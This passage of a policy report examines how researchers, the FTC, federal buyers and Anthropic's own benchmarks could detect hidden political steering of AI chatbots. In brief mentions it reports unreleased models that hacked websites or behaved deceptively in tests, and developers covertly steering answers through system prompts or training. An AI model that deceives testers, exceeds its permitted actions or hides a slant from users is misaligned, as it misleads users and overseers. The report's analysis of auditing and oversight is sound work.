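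Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. Either way, the regulator in the company's country decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's. Someone who wants to compare ChatGPT with Google Search has to file two applications. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough.

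The regulator has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, the applicants become vetted researchers and the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the dates and the conditions of access. The regulator also posts a summary on the portal. The company therefore knows what the researchers are looking for, which makes the procedure better suited to studying past records than to detecting wrongdoing as it happens.

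The regulator also decides how the researchers will see the data. The company may have to send them files, or let them work in a secure processing environment that the data never leaves. Whoever runs that environment must log what the researchers access. If the company runs it, the company could learn which records interest them. But the company may not restrict their analytical tools, or tell them to delete data, unless the regulator included this in the request.

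### When the company objects

The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so only by claiming that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator must then consider whether the company has backed up its claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce it.

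According to the preamble to the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but not a ground for automatic refusal. A company that proves its records contain trade secrets should therefore expect stricter security around them, and would need a stronger argument to withhold them altogether. Meta itself ruled on such objections in the 2020 election studies.

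If the regulator decides against a company, the company can ask for mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The regulator can decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more working days. If they reach no agreement, the regulator's decision stands, though either side can go to court at any stage.

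The 80 working days for the application take 16 weeks, the company's 15 days take about two, and the 65 working days for mediation take another 13. The total is 31 weeks, or about seven months, not counting the regulator's time to rule on the objection, public holidays or any lawsuit.

Vetted researchers must publish their results free of charge, but they may not show the data to anyone outside the approved team, including the reviewers of their paper. Adding a colleague or using the same data for a new project requires a new application. A sceptic would have to go through the whole application procedure to check a vetted researcher's finding, but can rerun Bućan and colleagues' audit from their published prompts and answers.

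### The first year of applications

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and some concerned AI features. A Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that no researcher had yet obtained access but thought regulators were getting closer.

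Four months later, regulators had still not approved any applicants and were going through several rounds of questions with them, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. She said this in a talk in Hamburg on 16 September, which Bruns (2026) recorded in notes titled *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a later approval.

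In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe in detail their failed attempt to get data from TikTok. They and a colleague, who worked at two Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not supply reliably, and for non-public records such as reported content and the internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules.

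The research team applied for platform data through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply. But the Dutch regulator only gave an opinion, and the Irish regulator made the decision under Irish law. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions. It found that the team had not proved its affiliation, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. It also wanted more information on the team's commercial independence, its security arrangements, why it needed these data for this period, and how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

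Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators published detailed guidance, and they prepared the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal request that could be challenged in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the start.

Their advice is sensible, but it also shows how few groups can use this right. Two members of the team had taken part in a European pilot project on this procedure, and they worked full-time at universities that have such staff. A small nonprofit would find applying harder. One early team's mistakes also can't explain why no other application had succeeded by mid-September. This application failed before any request reached TikTok, so it didn't settle whether a company could keep its internal guidelines secret.

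AlgorithmWatch, the group that abandoned its Instagram study under pressure from Facebook, made the data application closest to a chatbot audit. It first asked for data about chatbots on 17 February 2024, before that year's European Parliament elections, but the application procedure did not open for another 20 months. When it did, the group requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that in September 2025 several of these summaries named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office.

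AlgorithmWatch's application is about traffic rather than accuracy. The group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, because publishers who lose readers may stop producing reliable news. It filed with the German regulator in the first week. The outcome is not public, but Weller reported no approvals more than ten months later, so the application was either still pending or had failed.

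Researchers also have trouble knowing what to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller has so far found these superficial. Applicants may ask for records outside the catalogues, but they first have to guess that the records exist, as the academics who worked with Meta did.

### A hypothetical request to OpenAI

Suppose two political scientists at a Dutch university suspect that ChatGPT began to favour one side's newspapers shortly before a national election. They ask OpenAI for every version of the system prompt that ChatGPT's search function used in the EU in the six weeks before the vote, with the time of each change. They also ask for daily counts of the websites ChatGPT cited when users asked about the election, but not the text of any conversation. The Irish regulator would probably decide on the request, because OpenAI serves European users through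 a company in Dublin.

| Condition | How the request would fare | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Easy for university staff with papers in the right language | Little |
| Independence from commercial interests | Good if OpenAI has not paid them | Whether free API credits from OpenAI would disqualify them |
| Disclosure of funding | Routine | Little |
| Security and data protection | Easy for prompts without users' details, harder for records drawn from conversations | What safeguards the regulator would want for chatbot data |
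| Necessity and proportionality | The short period and narrow topic help | Whether the researchers could simply question ChatGPT themselves |
| Contribution to research on systemic risk | Strong, since the DSA lists elections | Whether the strictest duties cover answers written without a web search |
| Free publication of results | The researchers can promise this | Whether they could quote a prompt |

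The researchers have a good case that both parts of their request are necessary. Asking ChatGPT their own questions would show which sources it can cite, but not which ones voters saw. The copies of ChatGPT's system prompt already in circulation may be incomplete or out of date. Under the delegated act, researchers can justify asking the company for data on the grounds that the data available elsewhere is poor or unreliable.

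OpenAI might respond that a system prompt is not "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. Platforms prefer to read it as ready-made sets of anonymous statistics, but the Irish regulator's guide says that researchers may request any type of data. The delegated act's examples include records of changes to content moderation systems and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users. These examples come from social media and online shops, but the preamble says the list is expected to evolve. The researchers seem to have the better argument, though no regulator has had to decide the question.

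The researchers could also request citation counts as their data and the prompt history as documentation. A company must supply any documentation that researchers need to understand the data, and the delegated act lists changelogs as an example. If citations of one newspaper doubled overnight, nobody could interpret the jump without knowing what OpenAI had changed that day. OpenAI could still object that the documentation would create a security weakness, but it would then have to offer an alternative where possible. A summary such as "improved source selection" would be useless for detecting steering, so the researchers would need to request the exact wording of the prompts from the start.

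The citation counts have a different weakness. OpenAI may never have sorted its users' questions by topic, so the counts may not exist, and a company can object to a request for data it does not have. The regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI must produce new counts from records it already holds. Researchers could avoid that dispute by requesting the underlying conversations, but these contain the private messages of a great many people, so the request would probably fail as disproportionate.

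For the prompts, OpenAI would more likely rely on trade secrets and security. The security argument has some force, because someone who knows a model's exact instructions can write messages to get around them. But xAI publishes its prompts for Grok, and the researchers want old versions. OpenAI would struggle to show that letting two people read those versions in a secure environment would cause severe harm. A regulator applying the delegated act's test would probably tighten the conditions of access and allow the request.

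Those conditions might limit what the researchers could prove. If they found an instruction in the prompt for ChatGPT to prefer certain newspapers, but the text had to stay in the secure environment, they could not run the model with and without the instruction to test its effect. They should therefore also ask for the results of any A/B test in which OpenAI compared the old prompt with the new one. Staff messages might show why OpenAI added the instruction, but they contain employees' personal data, and the researchers would struggle to show that they needed the messages to study risks to elections.

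The researchers might also be unable to quote the line in the prompt. The regulator can require a non-disclosure agreement as a condition of access, so the researchers might be able to publish only that a change to the prompt on a certain date favoured some newspapers. OpenAI could dispute that description, and readers would have no text to check it against.

A decision on an application filed on 4 January 2027 would be due at the end of April, the month France is scheduled to elect its president. If OpenAI used every step available to it, the researchers would not get the data before August. Applying before OpenAI's duties begin might save time, since the delegated act defines a data provider simply as a designated service, but whether the Irish regulator would accept an early application is also untested.

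## American regulators, government buyers and the First Amendment

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so American researchers have no regulator to ask for access to a chatbot company's records. However, the FTC can investigate a company it suspects of deceiving consumers, and federal agencies that buy AI models can make disclosure a condition of the sale. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, restricts the FTC much more than it restricts government buyers.

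### How steering could deceive consumers

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had ordered it to issue one the previous December. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the test the agency has applied since 1984, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decisions (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026).

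The FTC argues that by selling chatbots as tools for solving problems, companies imply that the answers are the best the technology can reasonably produce. Some companies also advertise accuracy outright. The proposal quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC adds that consumers believe what chatbots tell them, citing a finding that they accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. PPC Land traces this figure to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, which is weak support for a claim about consumers in general. The FTC concludes that if a company secretly trains its model to serve some other aim, consumers are not getting what the company led them to expect.

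*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, gives the agency's main example, in which a developer secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices". The developer's motive makes no difference, whether it is acting on its own politics, giving in to public pressure or trying to comply with a state law.

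The three-part test does not mention intent, but intent still matters because the proposal excludes errors that come from the limits of the technology. To tell steering from error, the FTC would usually need evidence from inside the company. In February 2025, for example, Grok had an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Trump. This would be a good test case if xAI was already advertising Grok as truth-seeking, because the instruction would have contradicted the advertisement. xAI would reply that an employee had acted without approval, so the company had never designed Grok that way. To rebut this, the FTC would need records of who knew about the edit.

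### What a company would have to tell users

Under the proposal, a company could keep its slant and avoid liability by disclosing it. Steptoe reports that the FTC's example is a clear and conspicuous notice that the system puts some aims ahead of what users ask for and expect. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The disclosure would have to be more prominent and persistent the more it contradicts what users would otherwise expect.

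Steptoe notes that the FTC gives companies little guidance on what disclosure would be adequate. A label above every answer about immigration would probably be enough, though few companies would want to add one, and a single notice at sign-up might not be. PPC Land also notes that the proposal does not distinguish routine safety training from ideological steering, so a company could be unsure whether it has anything to disclose.

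Inside Privacy explains that the FTC infers consumers' expectations partly from what companies say and partly from the basic appeal of AI systems as tools that solve problems and provide information. A company that never promised accuracy could therefore still face a claim that its product implied accuracy, and most of the legal dispute is about this implied promise.

### Colorado's law and the missing final version

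The proposal also criticises a Colorado AI law, which the state legislature rewrote in May 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law can make AI companies liable when their customers' use of a system leads to discriminatory outcomes. The FTC argues that a company might distort accurate outputs to avoid this liability, and would deceive users if it did so without telling them. In the FTC's view, federal law would then override the state law where the two conflict, under a doctrine called implied preemption.

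The FTC's argument assumes that reducing discrimination makes a system less accurate. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, more than a decade of research on AI systems contradicts this. For instance, correcting a hiring tool that underrates qualified women makes it more accurate. The argument works only where a company evens out results by making its predictions less accurate.

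The legal argument for preemption is also doubtful. The International Center for Law & Economics commented that established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". It suggested that the agency might mean only that obeying a state law is no defence to a federal charge of deception, and said that explaining this clearly could be useful. In joint comments, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept this narrower point but say that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. No federal court has ruled on the preemption theory. In a separate case, xAI is challenging Colorado's law on constitutional grounds with the Justice Department's support, and in April 2026 the court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it.

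Colorado's law matters little for political steering, because the revised version covers automated decisions, not what a chatbot tells people about abortion. But it helps explain why the proposal exists, since Trump's order had asked the FTC specifically about state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from a think tank that favours light regulation, supports the agency on state laws and rejects the rest of the proposal. It counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, mostly in the states, and recommends that the FTC address the patchwork without policing algorithms' outputs.

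The five-seat Commission approved the proposal 2–0, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The official record, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), lists the document as proposed, and there was no public sign of a final version by early December 2026. A final version would not bind courts or create new duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC could bring a case under Section 5 without a final statement.

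### The FTC's power to demand records

The FTC can investigate a company before suing it by sending a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents and testimony. This is the strongest power any American regulator has for auditing steering, because the agency could ask for the history of a system prompt, the instructions to human raters and the messages about both.

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they are part of an investigation the FTC began that summer.

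Curi's account does not mention ideological steering. The marketing materials could help the FTC show what the companies had promised about accuracy, but the investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC can also order companies to write reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In September 2025 it used that power on seven chatbot companies, mainly to ask about children's safety. As of early December 2026, the FTC was not known to have used either power to examine a chatbot's politics.

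Even if it did, outsiders might learn little, because the FTC generally has to keep what it collects confidential. The evidence normally becomes public only if the agency brings a case, and then only in part. Companies can also fight the demands in court. In May 2026 a federal court held that the FTC's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment, according to Techdirt, a technology blog sharply critical of the agency. An AI company questioned about its chatbot's opinions would probably cite that ruling. The agency is also close to the White House, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's task force on AI.

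### What the government can require as a buyer

A government that buys a chatbot can ask questions that would be hard to defend coming from a regulator. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned it into instructions for agencies that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo also known as M-26-04, told agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models:

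- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model is a nonpartisan tool, and that its developer does not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

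The second principle allows a slant that users can see, and the executive order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt. Like the FTC's approach, the order is aimed mainly at slants that a company hides.

Every vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, user guides, and a "card" summarising the model, the system or its data. The vendor must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. None of this would reveal steering unless the vendor chose to describe it in the card.

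An agency that needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, may ask for enhanced disclosures. These include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. An agency may also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. If OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to satisfy the European Commission or to comply with Colorado's rules, an American agency could ask what it had changed.

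Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Resellers are a bigger obstacle to an audit of steering, because agencies often buy models through them and what they can disclose depends on how far the developer cooperates.

Agencies must describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. If a model breaks the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract for default. The rules apply to new contracts. They also apply to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", at the latest before an agency uses an option to extend them. The rules do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there.

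The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but some of its effects could last longer. The Department of Energy's instructions to its contracting officers stay in force until the department replaces or cancels them, and a clause in a signed contract would not end just because the memo expired.

### How the Energy Department wrote its clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, shows how the memo can become a contract term. The vendor must promise that, by default, its system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The executive order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments, but this promise covers what the system does, whatever the cause. To show a breach, the department would therefore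 need only a measured lean, not proof of steering.

That makes the clause much easier to enforce, perhaps too easy. GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama might already be in breach, judging by the approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected. The department does not say which baseline it would use, so a vendor can't know in advance whether it complies. An official who wanted to drop a vendor could probably find a test that the vendor fails.

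The vendor must test its own model for political bias and give the department summary results on request. The clause is unclear about who designs the tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". If the vendor writes them, it can choose questions on which its model does well. The department's instructions also mention independent testing, but the clause does not specify who would carry it out.

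Another provision, more useful to an auditor, requires the vendor to give written notice before it makes material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content moderation. Academic auditors have no right to such notice. However, the list does not include the system prompt. The department can ask about system prompts, but the vendor only has to provide information "sufficient to describe" them. A vendor might therefore offer a paraphrase, which could omit an important instruction.

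A vendor that breaks the clause first gets time to fix the problem at its own expense. The department can then withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract. These penalties are more flexible than termination alone, which an agency might hesitate to use once its staff depend on a model.

The clause does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its laboratories. It also does not require anyone to publish test results, so the department could learn that a model leaned heavily to one side and have it corrected without the public hearing about it.

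### Grok in federal use

Grok is the obvious test of whether agencies intend to enforce the principles. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint to OMB from a coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The coalition argued that Grok was "neither objective nor neutral" and that buying it violated the executive order. Its examples included Grok's replies about "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll.

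In March 2026 Hickok wrote that the administration had not acted on this evidence and was expanding its use of Grok. The model was available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million military and civilian staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of them.

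The complaint is reasonable but does not prove a breach. Its examples come from the public Grok, and xAI may supply the government with a different version. Outsiders can't check, because the government has not published which versions it buys or how it tests them. Some military use may also fall under the exception for national security systems. xAI blamed the South Africa replies on an unauthorised edit that it had removed, so an agency could treat the problem as corrected.

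The timing of the contracts also protects vendors. In September 2025, three months before Vought issued the memo, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. If nobody amends or extends that agreement, it could run until about March 2027 without the new terms. Hickok wants agencies to review every existing contract now and suspend those that don't comply.

Hickok also objects that vendors assess themselves. An earlier OMB memo requires independent evaluation of AI systems that agencies buy, but M-26-04 does not mention it. Complaints about biased outputs often go only to the vendor, though M-26-04 does tell agencies to set up their own processes for reports from staff. The results of self-assessment depend heavily on the vendor's candour. In its model card for Grok 4, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave little detail about its response, and the card for Grok 4.1 does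 not contain the word "bias".

### The objection from *Moody v. NetChoice*

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the government may choose what it buys, and that the executive order "may well be permissible" for that purpose. They object to the FTC applying similar ideas to products that companies sell to everyone else. They rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts.

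The Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they decide which posts to display and how, and that the government may not "un-bias" private speech to achieve a balance it prefers. The three groups argue that an AI company makes the same kind of choice when it selects training text, rewards some answers over others and writes a system prompt. They add that users have their own right to receive the answers.

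If they are right, the companies that steer their models most deliberately have the best claim to First Amendment protection, because a partisan line in a system prompt is plainly someone's speech, while a lean that nobody chose is harder to describe that way. The FTC and the executive order both focus on intentional choices, which are the hardest to prove and may also be the hardest to regulate.

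*Moody* does not settle the matter, because it concerned companies that arranged other people's posts under written standards, and the Court left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also questioned whether a decision a company delegates to an AI tool is still a person's expressive choice. A court could decide that a chatbot's answers deserve less protection than a newspaper's editorials. Such a ruling would help the FTC more against an unintended lean than against deliberate steering, because deliberate steering is a person's choice.

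### The agency's answer

The FTC's best reply is that it is holding companies to what they tell consumers. The proposal does not forbid any political position and would not threaten a company that openly sells a conservative or progressive chatbot. The FTC describes the possible deception as pursuing *undisclosed* ideological objectives that conflict with what companies tell consumers. American law gives little protection to misleading commercial claims, and a claim can be misleading even if it is about politics.

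Several commenters found merit in the FTC's proposal. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, wrote that it addresses "a genuine consumer protection concern", since people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it aims materially different from those they would reasonably expect. Sayyed thought several parts rested on sound Section 5 principles but others departed significantly from them. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from FDD, a national security think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, because these systems increasingly stand between Americans and the information they read.

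The critics, three advocacy groups, also agree that the FTC may act when a company makes a false claim about what its product can do. The agency has already done so against DoNotPay, which said its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against a company that misstated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. If a company advertised that its chatbot takes no side in politics while its system prompt told the chatbot to favour one party, the FTC could bring a similar case. It would compare the advertisement with the prompt, without having to decide which political answers are correct.

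The two sides disagree about the implied promise of accuracy. To show that a company broke it, the FTC would have to judge the answers themselves. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes the proposal, argues that the agency's authority covers commercial speech, and that the FTC has generally avoided conflict with the First Amendment by staying well within this limit. An answer about immigration policy is not an advertisement, even if the user subscribes to the service that produced it.

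The advocacy groups compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must either print the truth, as an agency sees it, or carry a warning about their ideology. A defender of the FTC could reply that newspaper readers know about editorial lines, while many people think of a chatbot as something like a calculator. Neither side has much evidence about what users believe. The groups point out that the proposal cites no consumer survey, although the FTC expects companies to back up their own claims. They also note that xAI and Anthropic advertise different qualities, which suggests that consumers can see that chatbots differ. But a user may notice that one chatbot sounds blunter than another without suspecting that either has a hidden political aim. A survey of what users assume would help settle the disagreement.

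The proposal's examples weaken the agency's claim to be neutral between viewpoints. It refers to companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy, and the three groups cite this language as evidence of viewpoint discrimination. But the proposal's general rule would apply equally to a company that secretly steered its chatbot to the right. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the rule and the examples.

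The groups also worry that a company unsure what is allowed may change its chatbot to avoid an expensive investigation, and that no judge would review that decision. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that even informal pressure from a state commission could amount to unlawful censorship of books. Political resistance might restrain the agency sooner than the courts do. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the FTC proposed limits in 1978 on television advertisements for sugary foods aimed at children, and how Congress then cut back the agency's powers.

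### Three demands the government might make

Suppose a company's system prompt instructs its chatbot to stress the cost to households whenever users ask about a carbon tax. Officials who discovered this instruction could demand that the company change the answers, describe its ideology to users, or publish the prompt.

| Demand | From a regulator | From a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Change the answers | Very likely to fail unless the company broke a specific promise | Generally allowed for the model the agency buys |
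| State an ideology | Likely to fail, since it compels a contested statement | Easier to defend as a contract term, though hard to word |
| Disclose the existing system prompt | Has the best chance, but untested | Already available under M-26-04 |

An order to delete the line, or to give the benefits of the tax equal space, would conflict directly with *Moody* because officials would have to decide what a balanced answer is. The company has the right to publish its view of carbon taxes even if that view is wrong or unfair. A government buyer has more freedom to set conditions because it is choosing what its own staff will use. That freedom is widest when the condition applies only to the product under contract, as the Energy Department's clause does. If an agency refused to buy a model until the company also changed its public chatbot, it would be using the contract to regulate other people's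 speech, and the company would have a much better case against the agency.

Requiring the company to tell users "this chatbot is designed to oppose carbon taxes" wouldn't change the chatbot's answers, but it could make the company say something it doesn't believe. The company may sincerely think its instruction makes the answers more accurate because other sources neglect the cost to households. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but a statement about the company's ideology is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. The advocacy groups also cite a 2015 appeals court ruling against a rule that made companies report whether their products were free of minerals that finance armed conflict in central Africa. The court objected to making a company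 publicly condemn itself.

The FTC could answer that it compels nothing, because a company may change its chatbot or its marketing instead of disclosing. That is a fair answer for a company that has advertised neutrality, since it can withdraw the advertisement. It is weaker for a company whose only promise is the implied one, because that company has nothing to withdraw and must either change its chatbot's answers or disclose.

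To publish its prompt, a company only has to release existing text. What the prompt instructs is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about whether the instruction is fair. The three groups think a law requiring publication may survive a challenge, even if the prompt counts as protected speech. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some level of transparency about system prompts. The America First Policy Institute, which also favours mandatory disclosure, adds that such documents could serve as evidence in defamation and negligence suits.

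The outcome is uncertain because some courts are reconsidering how to assess laws that require companies to disclose information. A company could argue that a system prompt resembles an editor's private instructions to reporters, which the government could not normally force a newspaper to print. It could also argue that publishing the prompt would help people get around its safeguards, though this argument would be weaker against confidential disclosure to a regulator or outside auditor than against public disclosure.

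A law that made companies publish a political bias score would be harder to defend than one that covered system prompts, because the score is an interpretation that depends on someone's choice of questions and baseline. The advocacy groups think existing benchmarks are too unreliable to require by law, though better ones might eventually qualify. For now, the groups suggest using benchmarks to check claims that companies make voluntarily. A company that advertised its chatbot as even-handed could then have to produce the test results behind the claim, and outside auditors could try to reproduce them.

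A duty to publish prompts would also change how companies steer their models. A company that wanted to hide the carbon tax instruction could delete it from the prompt and train the model to behave the same way. The published prompt would no longer show the instruction, and an auditor would need the training records to see what the company had done.

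## Company self-reports and assessors admitted by contract

A company that runs a chatbot can read its own prompts, training records and user conversations without anyone's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have each used this access to test their models for political bias and published the results. In late 2026 both also admitted outside assessors by contract. The companies had a large say in what was examined, both in their own tests and in the outside assessments.

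### Anthropic's mirrored prompts

Anthropic has reported on political bias in its new models since February 2025, at first using a manual test. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same kind of request written from opposite political sides, such as one about the Democrats' healthcare policies and one about the Republicans'. The pairs cover 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and summaries of the evidence for a position.

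Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two replies and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, "better" depends on the task. The grader considers evidence and persuasiveness for an argument, and originality and craft for a story. If it gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed, and a model's score is the percentage of even-handed pairs. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other should fail that pair.

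The grader also checks each reply for refusals and for any acknowledgement of the other side's case.

| Model | Tested with its system prompt | Even-handed pairs | Replies acknowledging the other side | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
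| GPT-5 | No | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The comparison slightly favours Claude because its system prompt tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, although Gemini came first without one.

Claude was grading itself, which could have biased the results, though it is some reassurance that it placed two competitors slightly above both Claude models. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade the replies to 250 prompts, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness. Both graders passed most pairs, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had passed 90%, they would have agreed on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92% would then cover 10 of the remaining 18 points, a kappa of about 0.56. Anthropic reports a kappa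 of 0.55, which it calls moderate. People grading in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive answer, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how heavily the grader weighs writing quality.

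### What a high score can hide

The score does not show whether the failures favour one side. At 95%, about 67 of the 1,350 pairs fail, and those failures could split evenly between left and right or all favour the same side. The grader chooses the better reply in each failed pair, so anyone who reruns the test can count the failures on each side. Anthropic's headline figures leave out that count, although it would be more useful than the score for detecting steering.

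The test also has no neutral questions. Suppose Claude's instructions told it to stress the cost to households whenever a user asked what a carbon tax is. Claude could still write equally good essays for and against the tax on request, and score 100%. Anthropic lists other limits: the topics are mostly American, every topic has equal weight, and each test is one short prompt and one reply.

Anthropic's reported scores rose during 2026. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in April. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from fairer handling of requests to write funny political stories and requests to try to persuade the user. The card removes one weakness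 of the 2025 comparison by reporting results both with and without the Claude.ai system prompt. Three weeks later, Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

The trend is hard to interpret because Anthropic keeps updating the test, and the scores of older models change from one card to the next. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the comparison because it had not rerun that model on the new version of the test. Anthropic also rewards its models in training for traits much like the ones the test measures. This is a sensible way to make a model fairer, but it could raise the score faster than it improves the model in ways the test doesn't measure.

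In October Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its three 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, found that the Anthropic pages it checked did not give the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for this figure. The site ran its own test of 36 mirrored pairs of prompts, and judges from other companies passed two of the Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. The margins of error ran from 82% to 100%, so the result is consistent with a true rate of 99% or a much lower one.

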